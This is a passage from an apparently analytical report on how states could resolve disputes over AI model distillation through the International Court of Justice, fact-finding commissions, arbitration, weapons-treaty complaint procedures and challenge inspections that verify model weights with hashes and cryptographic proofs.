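Wingtech has also sued at home. In May 2026 it disclosed a case in a Guangdong court against three Nexperia companies and three Dutch executives under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). If State B had a similar law, Beta could sue under it without a treaty or an investment abroad, but could probably collect only from the defendant's property in State B.

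## Talks, fact-finding, arbitration and the International Court of Justice

No international court can decide a case against a state without that state's consent. WTO members consented when they joined, and states that sign investment treaties usually consent in advance to investors' claims. Any other case over a derivative requires separate consent, and the United States and China have given each other very little of it.

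### Consent to the International Court

The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, so Alpha and Beta could not appear before it. Every UN member is a party to the Court's Statute, but this only gives a state access to the Court. The Court also needs the states' consent to hear a particular case, which usually comes in one of three ways.

| Way of consenting | How it works | United States | China |
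|---|---|---|---|
| General declaration | A state accepts future cases from any state that has made the same promise | Made one in 1946 and ended it in 1986 | Has none. In 1972 the People's Republic refused to recognise the previous government's declaration |
| Treaty clause | A treaty sends disputes about its own terms to the Court | Has accepted some, and has left several after other states used them | Usually opts out of the clause when it joins a treaty |
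| Special agreement | Two states jointly send the Court a dispute they already have | Did so with Canada in 1981, over a sea boundary | Never |

About 75 states have a general declaration in force, many with exceptions. If State A and State B were among them, State B could rely on State A's exceptions as well as its own. A claimant without any of these forms of consent can still file a case and invite the respondent to accept it. France accepted such an invitation from Djibouti in 2006, but China would have no reason to accept one.

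States can also withdraw their consent to the Court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its declaration accepting compulsory jurisdiction after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case about US support for the contras. In 2018 the Court ordered the United States to exempt humanitarian goods from its sanctions on Iran, and the same day the United States announced that it was leaving the 1955 treaty on which Iran had based the case. Both cases continued, but later cases against the United States could not be brought on either basis.

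Of the existing treaties that let disputes go to the Court, the UN cybercrime convention, adopted in December 2024, probably fits these disputes best. It requires parties to make computer fraud a crime, which might cover 20,000 false accounts. But it also lets parties opt out of the Court's jurisdiction, and the United States did not sign it when China did in October 2025.

State A's best chance is therefore a clause in the invented treaty on derivatives that gives the Court jurisdiction. The Court could then decide whether State B had broken the treaty, and it could appoint its own experts to examine N. In *Corfu Channel*, it sent naval experts to the Albanian coast to check whether lookouts there would have noticed someone laying mines.

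### What an advisory opinion could settle

The Court also gives advisory opinions, which are not binding and do not need the consent of the states concerned. States cannot request one, but the UN General Assembly can, and neither the United States nor China has a veto there. Some UN agencies can too, but only on questions within their own work.

The Assembly could ask the Court whether states must stop companies on their territory from extracting other countries' models. An answer would help settle whether a duty of prevention exists without a treaty, which is the weakest part of State A's claim. The request would be risky for State A, because the Court might well answer that no such duty exists, and State B would quote that answer in later arguments.

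The Assembly could not sensibly ask the Court whether N descends from M. It may ask only legal questions, and the Court's predecessor declined a similar request in the *Eastern Carelia* case of 1923. Finland and Russia disagreed about whether Russia had made a binding promise on the region's autonomy. Russia refused to take part, and the judges would have had to investigate the facts without it. The present Court is less reluctant, and in 2019 it gave an opinion on the Chagos Islands despite Britain's objection that the matter was really a dispute between Britain and Mauritius. But that opinion did not depend on records that only an absent government could produce.

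### Commissions of inquiry

Two governments that will not let a court judge their dispute may still agree to an inquiry into the facts. The Hague Convention of 1907, to which both the United States and China are parties, provides for commissions of inquiry into disputed facts. Unless the parties choose otherwise, each appoints two of the five members, and those four choose the fifth. The commission's report contains only findings of fact, and the parties are free to decide how to respond.

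The best-known inquiry took place under the earlier, 1899 version of the convention. In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, killing two fishermen and sinking a boat. The Russians said they had seen Japanese torpedo boats. Britain came close to war, but within five weeks the two governments agreed on a commission of five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary.

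The admirals sat in Paris and heard from fishermen and from Russian officers who had left the fleet in Spain to testify. In February 1905, four months after the shooting, they reported that no torpedo boats had been there and, with the Russian member dissenting, that opening fire was not justified. They added that their findings did not discredit the Russian admiral's military ability or humanity. Russia paid about £65,000. This reassurance about the admiral probably made it easier for Russia to pay, and a panel that found against Beta might need similar tact.

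The commission in the *Red Crusader* inquiry of 1962 had no British or Danish members, although the dispute was between Britain and Denmark. A Danish frigate had arrested a Scottish trawler near the Faroe Islands on suspicion of illegal fishing. The trawler fled with two Danish sailors on board, and the frigate fired at it. Through an exchange of diplomatic notes, the two states set up a commission made up of a Belgian lawyer, a French lawyer and a Dutch captain. After receiving written arguments and hearing witnesses, the commission found no proof that the trawler had fished inside the forbidden zone and concluded that the frigate had used excessive force. Each side had lost on something, and in 1963 they dropped their claims against each other.

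The *Tubantia* inquiry is closer to a dispute about descent. After the Dutch liner *Tubantia* sank in 1916, investigators found pieces of a torpedo in its lifeboats and traced them to German torpedo number 2033. Germany answered that, according to its records, a submarine had fired that torpedo at a British warship ten days earlier and missed. In 1922 a commission rejected this explanation and found that the torpedo had sunk the liner. Germany later paid compensation. Beta's claim that M's answers reached N by an innocent route is the same kind of defence, and a commission could test it against Beta's files.

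The commission may not see the files, because under the 1907 convention each party need help only as fully as it "may think possible". State B could therefore join an inquiry and still withhold Beta's training data. The convention also recommends inquiries only for disputes that involve neither honour nor vital interests, and governments now describe AI as a vital interest. The parties can avoid both problems by agreeing to stronger terms. The UN's 1997 convention on shared rivers, for example, lets one party start a fact-finding inquiry without the other's agreement, and obliges both to give the commission information and access to their territory.

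### A question for a technical panel

States A and B could set up such a panel without agreeing on whether distillation is lawful. An invented version of its instructions might read:

*M means every version of Alpha's model that answered customers before N's release. N means the weight file that Beta published, identified by the attached hash. The panel shall determine:*

1. *whether Beta started N from M's weights, or from an altered or merged copy of them;*
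2. *whether Beta trained N on answers that M had generated and, if so, on roughly how many;*
3. *whether Beta got those answers from the accounts in Annex 1, from a data seller, from another model's training data or from the public web;*
4. *how often the panel's methods wrongly flag unrelated models, and which other explanations it considered.*

*If the evidence does not support an answer, the panel shall say so. It shall not decide whether anyone broke the law.*

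A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Including the hash prevents Beta from submitting a retrained model under the old name. The panel has to estimate the number of answers and trace their route because even a few dozen stray answers can produce a positive test.

The draft leaves out how much N gained from M. State A would want to know, but the only direct way to find out is to train N again without M's answers and compare the two models. For a large model this could cost millions of dollars, and the panel would first have to agree with Beta on what data to use instead. The draft also leaves out what Beta's managers knew, which is for lawyers to establish by questioning witnesses, not for engineers.

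Alpha would have to supply its logs and M's weights, and State B would have to order Beta to supply its training data and checkpoints. Neither company's staff should sit on the panel or see the other company's files. Without State B's order, the panel probably could not answer the second and third questions.

State B has less obvious reasons to agree. If Beta is innocent, its checkpoints and data could clear it in weeks, as Upstage's records helped to do in South Korea. If State B does not know whether Beta is guilty, or suspects that it is, State B gains little unless State A offers something, such as suspending sanctions while the panel works. State B might also insist that the panel examine whether State A's companies distilled its own companies' models. State A should probably accept that, because a panel that investigates only one side will look biased.

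### Arbitration and mass claims

Arbitration goes further than an inquiry because the award is binding. The states choose the arbitrators and the question. They can also choose the law, which is valuable when there is no clear existing rule, as with distillation.

The United States and Britain used arbitration after the American Civil War. Private shipyards in Britain had built warships for the Confederacy, among them the *Alabama*, and the United States accused Britain of failing to stop them. In an 1871 treaty, the two governments told the arbitrators to apply three rules, including a duty of "due diligence" to prevent such shipbuilding, although Britain denied that these rules had been the law at the time. In 1872 the arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million. States A and B could likewise instruct a tribunal to assume that each state had a duty to prevent extraction through false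 accounts, without admitting that any such duty existed.

A treaty can also commit a state to arbitration before it knows what the dispute will be. The Philippines, for example, started a case against China over the South China Sea in 2013 under the UN law of the sea convention. China refused to take part, lost in 2016 and still rejects the award. The tribunal could decide the case without China's help because satellite images and old surveys provided much of the evidence it needed. A tribunal examining N could download the weights, but it would have no similar outside source for Beta's training data.

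The American accusations involve six Chinese companies and at least four American ones, so separate arbitrations would repeat much of the work. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal shows how one body can handle many company claims. The two countries created it in January 1981 as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. It has nine members, three chosen by each state and three from other countries. Claimants had a year to file and brought about 3,800 private claims. Around 2,800 of these were for less than $250,000, and in 1990 the governments settled the remaining small claims together for $105 million. The tribunal has awarded American claimants more than $2 billion.

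A tribunal modelled on the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal would suit distillation disputes in one respect, because a single examination of Moonshot's training data could answer every American developer's claim about Kimi K3. It would have to accept claims against private companies like Moonshot, whereas American companies could claim only against Iran and bodies it controlled. It would also need a different source of money for awards. The Iranian awards were backed by an account that held $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets and that Iran had to top up, but the United States holds no comparable pool of Chinese developers' money. American control over access to chips might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it would not provide money to pay damages to developers like Anthropic.

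### The channels between Washington and Beijing

None of the channels the two governments opened in 2026 is a court, an inquiry or an arbitration. The table compares the channels' official descriptions with the dispute over distillation.

| Channel | Official purpose | Could it discuss distillation? |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | Yes, if both sides put it on the agenda |
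| AI incident channel | Communicate about AI incidents | Only if they treat it as an incident |
| Board of Trade | Manage trade in "non-sensitive goods" | Probably not |
| Board of Investment | Discuss investment issues | Only indirectly, for example through state funding of developers |

Trump and Xi created the two boards in Beijing in May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives them the purposes in the table and does not mention any power to settle disputes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* called them "a management device" and read the phrase "non-sensitive goods" as excluding AI and export controls. The Board of Trade's work so far fits that reading. The board began operating in the week of Xi's September visit to Washington, and most of the tariff cuts under discussion are on goods such as farm products and holiday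 decorations, according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The AI dialogue had more promise. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries' trade negotiators discussed unspecified AI issues in New York a few days before the summit. But the official Chinese list of results, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), mentions neither distillation nor intellectual property. It says the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", and the White House used almost the same words. Distillation could fit under "risks", but an exchange of views would not produce a finding.

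Washington does not seem to want more than that. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios, the official who accused Moonshot in July, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He would probably see a neutral panel with access to both countries' training records as a step in that direction.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the incident channel as a way for each government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is not meant for accusations of distillation, which concern the other side's companies and are rarely urgent enough for a hotline. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as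 an incident or what should happen after an alert.

The November talks did not change this, at least in public. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent planned to use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent's main result was an agreement that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither account of the meeting mentions distillation or says whether the AI dialogue held a separate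 session.

The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could agree there to set up a technical panel through a short exchange of notes, as Britain and Denmark did over the *Red Crusader*, but neither government has publicly proposed such a panel.

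## Complaints to a treaty organization

No treaty controls model weights, so State A has no organisation to complain to. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the only AI treaty meant to be binding, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that it creates no duties aimed at general-purpose models. By March 2026, 18 countries and the European Union had signed it, but it was not yet binding, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). The best guides to how a complaint might work are draft AI treaties, which no government has adopted, and the working treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

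Under most weapons treaties, the accusing state first asks the accused for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a council of member governments decides whether the accused broke the treaty. The council can then refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions.

### The most detailed draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, published a full draft agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed to halt work towards superintelligence by capping the computation used in training and supervising AI chips. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the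 agreement, with a technical body working under it.

Article XI of the draft deals with complaints:

1. The accusing state notifies the accused state, the council and the head of the technical body.
2. The accused acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
3. If this does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council to adjudicate. It can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site.
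4. The council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
5. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI work, make it give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include the use of force.

Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply. They shortened this to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and thought that even five might be too many. In a dispute about descent, five days is too long to stop N's weights from spreading, because people would have copied them around the world within hours of release. But State B could hardly learn in five days what Beta had put into its training data. It would be better to give State B five days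 to order Beta to preserve its records, and a month or two to provide the explanation.

A state can also meet a deadline without answering the question. In October 2021, 45 states used the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied in time, mostly with questions of its own.

### Adapting the draft to a dispute about descent

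State A would have little to complain about under the present text of MIRI's draft, which does not forbid making one model from another. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and, for models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10^23. A state must report any run above 10^22 before it starts.

Suppose Beta already had a model as large as M and trained it further on M's 12 million answers. By the earlier estimate, generating those answers took about 10^22 operations. Training on a token takes roughly three times as many operations as generating one, so one pass through the answers would take about 3 × 10^22. Beta could do this legally if State B reported it and the inspectors approved. If Beta's model were a tenth of the size, the run would take about 3 × 10^21 operations, and State B would not have to report it.

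The reporting duty would still help State A more than any other part of the draft. Reports must cover all training code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run on site. In an adapted treaty, the technical body could check the reported data for M's answers, which State A cannot do alone. The draft also protects whistleblowers, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them and offers them asylum, so a former Beta engineer could report an undeclared run.

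However, the treaty requires the technical body to give both governments everything it learns. Governments might accept that to prevent human extinction, but they would be much less willing to open their companies' training data to a rival in a commercial dispute. An adapted treaty should let the technical body report whether the disputed model descends from M without sharing the files. It would also need to add a ban on derivatives and a register where State A could deposit M's watermark keys before any dispute began.

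### A council of two

The council decides by consensus, so in a dispute between its two founding members, the accused could apparently block both an inspection and a finding against itself. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the council may act as a "neutral arbitrator", which is plausible if the complaint is about a third country but not if the United States is accusing China.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a similar arrangement worked between the United States and Russia. Joint commissions oversaw their START treaties on nuclear arms and also decided by consensus. The two governments resolved their disputes over START I through its commission and ordinary diplomacy. When the United States accused Russia of not complying with the successor treaty, New START, in January 2023, that treaty's commission had not met since October 2021. Russia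 suspended its participation in the treaty the following month. Consensus can settle technical disputes while both governments want the treaty to survive, but a dispute over distillation might begin when relations are already poor.

MIRI's draft lets parties act even when the council is blocked. Under Article XII, a party with "credible evidence" of prohibited work towards superintelligence can take Protective Actions without waiting for a finding. Except in emergencies, it must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, it can sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It must publish its reasons, and the council reviews the action afterwards. But that review also requires consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that it had acted on bad evidence.

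Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone might accept that risk. There is no comparable case for bombing a data centre over 20,000 false accounts, so an adapted treaty should not authorize force. It could still allow trade restrictions, but only after a finding.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would suit these disputes better. Its council has 15 members, five of them the permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected by region. A majority can find a violation, so neither the United States nor China could block a finding alone. The later draft gave the two countries control because they lead in AI and no agreement would work without them. This fairly reflects their power, but it leaves them without a usable procedure for complaints against each other.

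*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with inspections, but it proposes no procedure for complaints, votes or referrals. AI safety institutes, mostly national bodies that test models, would decide whether a powerful model poses an unacceptable risk. If it does, the member states would have to ensure that its development pauses. Experts at these institutes could probably learn to test whether one model was derived from another, but State B's own institute might be the only one with access to Beta's files, and State A would not trust that institute's answer.

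### How past complaints ended

Governments have made this kind of accusation many times under the weapons treaties. The table shows five complaints, with votes listed in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Complaint | Who decided, and the majority required | Vote | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, nuclear, 1993 | Nuclear agency's board: most of those voting | 28–2–4 | Urged North Korea to comply, without sanctions |
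| Iran, nuclear, 2005–06 | The same board | 22–1–12 on the breach, 27–3–5 on referral | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, nuclear, 2011 | The same board | 17–6–11 | Took no action |
| Syria, chemical, 2020–21 | Chemical weapons council: two-thirds of all members. Then the conference of all parties: two-thirds of those voting | 29–3–9, then 87–15–34 | Imposed no sanctions |
| Russia's complaint against the United States, biological, 2022 | Security Council: nine of 15 votes and no veto | 2–3–10 | Declined to investigate |

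The first three cases went through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which decides whether a country has broken its obligations. The board found against Syria with 17 votes, fewer than half its members, because abstentions do not count as votes.

In 1992, the agency's samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused inspectors access to two sites and, in March 1993, announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The board found North Korea in breach on 1 April. China opposed the finding but abstained in the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider leaving. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's reactors in 1994.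 The UN imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after North Korea tested a weapon in 2006.

Iran's case took longer. An exile group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, and the IAEA's head reported numerous breaches in November 2003. While Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate a settlement, the board waited until September 2005 to formally call the breaches non-compliance. The first UN sanctions came more than four years after the exposure.

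In the Syrian case, the agency concluded that a building Israel had bombed in 2007 was very likely an undeclared reactor. Russia and China voted against the finding in 2011 and opposed any action in the Security Council.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found a way to identify users of chemical weapons without the Security Council's approval. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW had been doing this in Syria's civil war. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the team's findings, and later that year Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the members of the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW its own attribution team.

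That team reported in April 2020 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its weapons and facilities. When Syria did not, the conference of all parties suspended its right to vote and hold office. This was a mild penalty for using nerve gas, but no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

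The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no council to judge complaints. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the convention until defectors exposed it. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both countries denied. The parties met in September but could not agree on a conclusion. Russia then became the first state to complain to the Security Council under the convention, and asked for a commission of Council members to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for the commission. UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, so the Council may have been right to reject the commission, but the United States could also have vetoed an investigation into a sound complaint against it.

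### Whether experts or governments make the finding

Experts are better placed than diplomats to decide whether N descends from M. The OPCW separated a similar technical question from the rest of a dispute in 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Britain identified the nerve agent and asked the OPCW to check the result. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed it, and the OPCW did not say in its report who had made or used the poison. Any member can ask for such technical help without the council's approval.

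A treaty on derivatives could give State A the same right. The technical body would compare M's weights and outputs with those of N, which anyone can download, and report the result with the test's false positive rate. If the comparison suggested distillation, the experts would still need Beta's records to rule out other explanations.

The Syrian attribution team went further and said who was responsible, but governments decided what to do about it. The same division of work would probably suit this case. The technical body would establish the facts about N and Beta, and the council would decide whether State B had done enough to stop Beta.

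Giving experts the final say on the facts does not remove politics. Russia has rejected the attribution team as illegitimate since its creation. Independent AI experts may also be hard to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that roughly 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and many of the people best able to examine N would have worked for Alpha, Beta or their competitors. The treaty would need conflict-of-interest rules and enough money to hire people away from those companies.

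### Whether the accused may vote

No rule stops a member of the IAEA's board from voting on its own case, although North Korea, Iran and Syria were not on the board when it found against them. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes the accuser and the accused only from the vote on whether to stop a challenge inspection. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful ways to settle it, but may vote on sanctions. Governments have largely ignored this abstention rule.

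Like the IAEA's statute, MIRI's earlier draft does not bar the accused state from voting, but that state would have only one of 15 votes. If both parties stepped aside, seven of the remaining 13 members could decide the case. On a council of two, excluding the accused would leave the accuser to judge the case alone, and excluding both would leave nobody to decide it.

One solution is to let the experts' finding stand unless every council member votes to reject it, as the WTO does with panel reports. Some in China are interested in the WTO as a model. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) cites the WTO's dispute settlement as an example for AI. A Beijing institute led the writing, and contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, both among the companies the American agencies accused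 in September. To avoid the WTO's problem with blocked appeals, an AI treaty should either have a working appeals body or allow no appeal.

### When a permanent member is accused

A referral to the Security Council would not lead to sanctions against China or the United States, since either could veto them. Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has held a debate after every veto, but it can only recommend measures. Members of a treaty organisation can do a little more, as when OPCW members voted Russia off the organisation's council in November 2023.

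The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. Under the Council resolution supporting the deal, a participant could report a serious breach, and earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote, but could not use its veto to stop their return. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, after the IAEA's board had again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to three. The sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China called the move invalid.

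The permanent members accepted this procedure for Iran. They would be much less likely to accept it for themselves, so it would help State A only if State B were a smaller country.

An AI treaty would have to rely on benefits that the organisation controls to penalise a permanent member. MIRI's draft reserves large clusters of AI chips for members, and losing access to new chips would hurt a developer far more than losing a vote hurt Syria. But American companies design most of these chips, so the penalty would affect China more than the United States, and China would probably realise this before signing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement in which no member can switch off another's AI infrastructure. Under such an agreement, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

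An accused state can also leave the treaty, as North Korea tried to do. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must cooperate in giving up its large chip clusters. Finke recommends four months, because a developer outside the agreement might build a large data centre in about that time and the members would need to respond. For a dispute over descent, 12 months is much better because the technical body could probably examine N and Beta's records in that time, while a state that had to give only four months' notice might delay until it had left. The state would still be responsible for what it did before leaving, but State A would have lost its easiest way to prove that responsibility.

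## Inspecting model weights on challenge

Anyone can download N, but Beta's training data and checkpoints are in State B, and outsiders can see them only with State B's permission. Weapons treaties handle this problem with challenge inspections. No treaty provides for challenge inspections of AI developers, so the rules have to come from the chemical weapons treaty and MIRI's drafts, and the technical methods have to come from research that is mostly at the prototype stage.

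### Who can start an inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and abstaining has the same effect as voting to let the inspection proceed.

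*Article X* of MIRI's earlier draft reverses this. A majority of the council must approve each inspection, so on a council of 15 the accuser needs eight votes, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The accused state must then open the site within 24 hours, but it need not accept more than 20 inspections a year unless a majority of the council changes the limit.

The chemical rule makes it easy to accuse a state and deals with abuse once the inspectors have reported, when the council considers whether the accuser misused its right and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost. MIRI's rule screens for abuse before an inspection. That would protect Beta from a rival that only wanted to look around, but State A would have to persuade eight governments while Beta still had sole access to its files. The yearly limit covers inspections of the accused state regardless of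 who requests them, so several minor complaints in spring could leave no room for a serious one in autumn. A treaty on derivatives would do better to adopt the chemical voting rule and limit how many inspections each state may request.

### A right that nobody has used

No member state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) pointed out that only member states can start an investigation, so the organisation's staff cannot do so themselves. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition missed an obvious opportunity in April 2018, when it bombed Syrian sites a week after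 a chemical attack in Douma instead of requesting an inspection.

The voting rule is unlikely to be the reason, since it already strongly favours the accuser. Governments probably do not want to reveal how they know about a site, and they may fear that inspectors who find nothing will clear the accused. They also had less confrontational options, such as the technical help Britain requested after the Skripal poisoning.

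By the end of May 2025, 51 OPCW members had not named the places where inspectors could enter their country, and 107 had not told the organisation which radio frequencies its teams could use. An AI treaty would need similar arrangements in advance, including agreed test software and a contact at each large cloud provider.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari proposed automatic inspections to get around governments' reluctance to accuse one another. A network would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and an unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection. They had studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties at a research sprint run by Uppsala University. They noted that challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the violator.

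Their data also support having an international body do the inspections. States inspected each other directly under 95 percent of the two-party mechanisms, but international institutions did the inspecting under 47 percent of the multilateral ones. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used the same data and found that institutions handled nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because State B could easily dismiss a finding by State A's own officials.

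The case for an automatic trigger is weaker in disputes about descent. Reluctance to accuse was hardly the obstacle in September, when the United States publicly named six Chinese companies. Data on computing use also would not reveal most derivatives, because training on M's answers looks like any other fine-tuning.

A better trigger would be a lineage test that the technical body runs on each important new open-weight model, using watermark keys and models that members have registered. The false positive rate would have to be very low. If the body compared 1,000 new models a year with 20 registered ones, a rate of 1 percent would produce about 200 false alarms a year, and one in a million would produce about one every 50 years.

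### Managed access at a chemical plant

Chemical plants also have secrets, which the Chemical Weapons Convention protects through managed access. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex to the treaty, lets the inspected state remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and have inspectors pick a random sample of buildings instead of seeing all of them. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid is unrelated to the accusation. The inspectors report how much access and cooperation they received.

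The rule on chemical samples is the best model for inspecting weights. The inspected state may restrict the analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, so inspectors get only a yes or a no from an instrument that could reveal a plant's whole recipe. A lineage test could likewise report only whether N descends from M. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that the comparison between chemicals and AI fails because AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits capabilities, but descent is a question of fact, much closer to whether a tank contains sarin.

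Some of the chemical rules would be useless or harmful here. Logging off the computers would hide the evidence. The timetable is also too slow, because the state gets 12 hours' notice before the inspectors enter the country and then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, a total of up to five days. A carefully deleted file may leave no trace, unlike chemicals, which leave residues in pipes and soil. If M's 12 million answers average 2,000 tokens, they total roughly 100 gigabytes of text, which fits on a memory stick.

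The convention's inspectors may check many of the vehicles leaving a site, but not the people. MIRI's earlier draft allows searches of people as well. Neither text covers network cables, although a 100-gigabit-per-second line could carry a 5.6-terabyte model off the site in under eight minutes.

### A procedure for weights

An inspection of an AI developer could have five steps:

1. State B orders Beta and its cloud provider to stop deleting files and to log everything that leaves their networks. The inspectors then list all the storage and record what it holds.
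2. Beta gives the inspectors hashes of N's weights, its checkpoints and its training data. Alpha does the same for M and its logs.
3. The inspectors check that the file Beta has committed to is the model its customers use, by comparing outputs.
4. A machine that both states trust runs the lineage test on those files.
5. The machine releases only the result that the states agreed on beforehand.

A hash commits Beta to a file without revealing it. Beta can cut a large model into about a million pieces, hash each piece, and hash the hashes in pairs until only one is left. It can later prove that any one piece belongs to the model by showing that piece and about 20 hashes, without revealing the rest. The hashes don't prove that Beta chose the right file, so the inspectors compare outputs.

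Inspectors can limit that comparison to a random sample. *If you can't trust then verify*, an August 2026 explanation of one inspection scheme, states that if *n* random checks all pass, one can be 95 percent sure that fewer than 3/*n* of all cases are bad. Suppose inspectors pick 300 answers at random from those Beta's customers received, and the committed file reproduces every one. They can then be 95 percent sure that less than 1 percent of the answers came from another model. To reproduce the answers, they would need Beta's exact settings, because models choose words partly at random and different chips round numbers differently. Without those settings, they could compare the probabilities that each model gives to the next word.

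### Finding a machine that both sides trust

The lineage test has to read both models without letting either side copy the other's. The most convenient way to do this is with secure hardware, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data even from the computer's owner. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which the chip hashes the weights at startup, then signs a statement that the model produced a particular output from particular inputs. An outsider such as a regulator can check the signature.

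But the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip, and State B will not trust a chip from State A. Scher and Thiergart doubted in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that existing AI chips could resist a well-resourced state.

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics rather than on a trusted chip. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, one party runs agreed code on its private data and proves that the result is correct, while the other sees only the result. The prover typically turns the calculation into equations that the verifier can test at random points. A false result would almost certainly fail these tests.

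Recent work tries to reduce the computation such checks require because, according to *TensorCommitments* (2026), the amount of computation determines whether verification happens at all. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to every intermediate value in the model's calculation, and the verifier checks the arithmetic along a random path from the output back to the input. The method assumes that someone computed the commitment to the weights correctly, and it does not hide how the model's units connect. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a trusted registrar commits to the weights before anyone uses the model, but this method is designed for public models.

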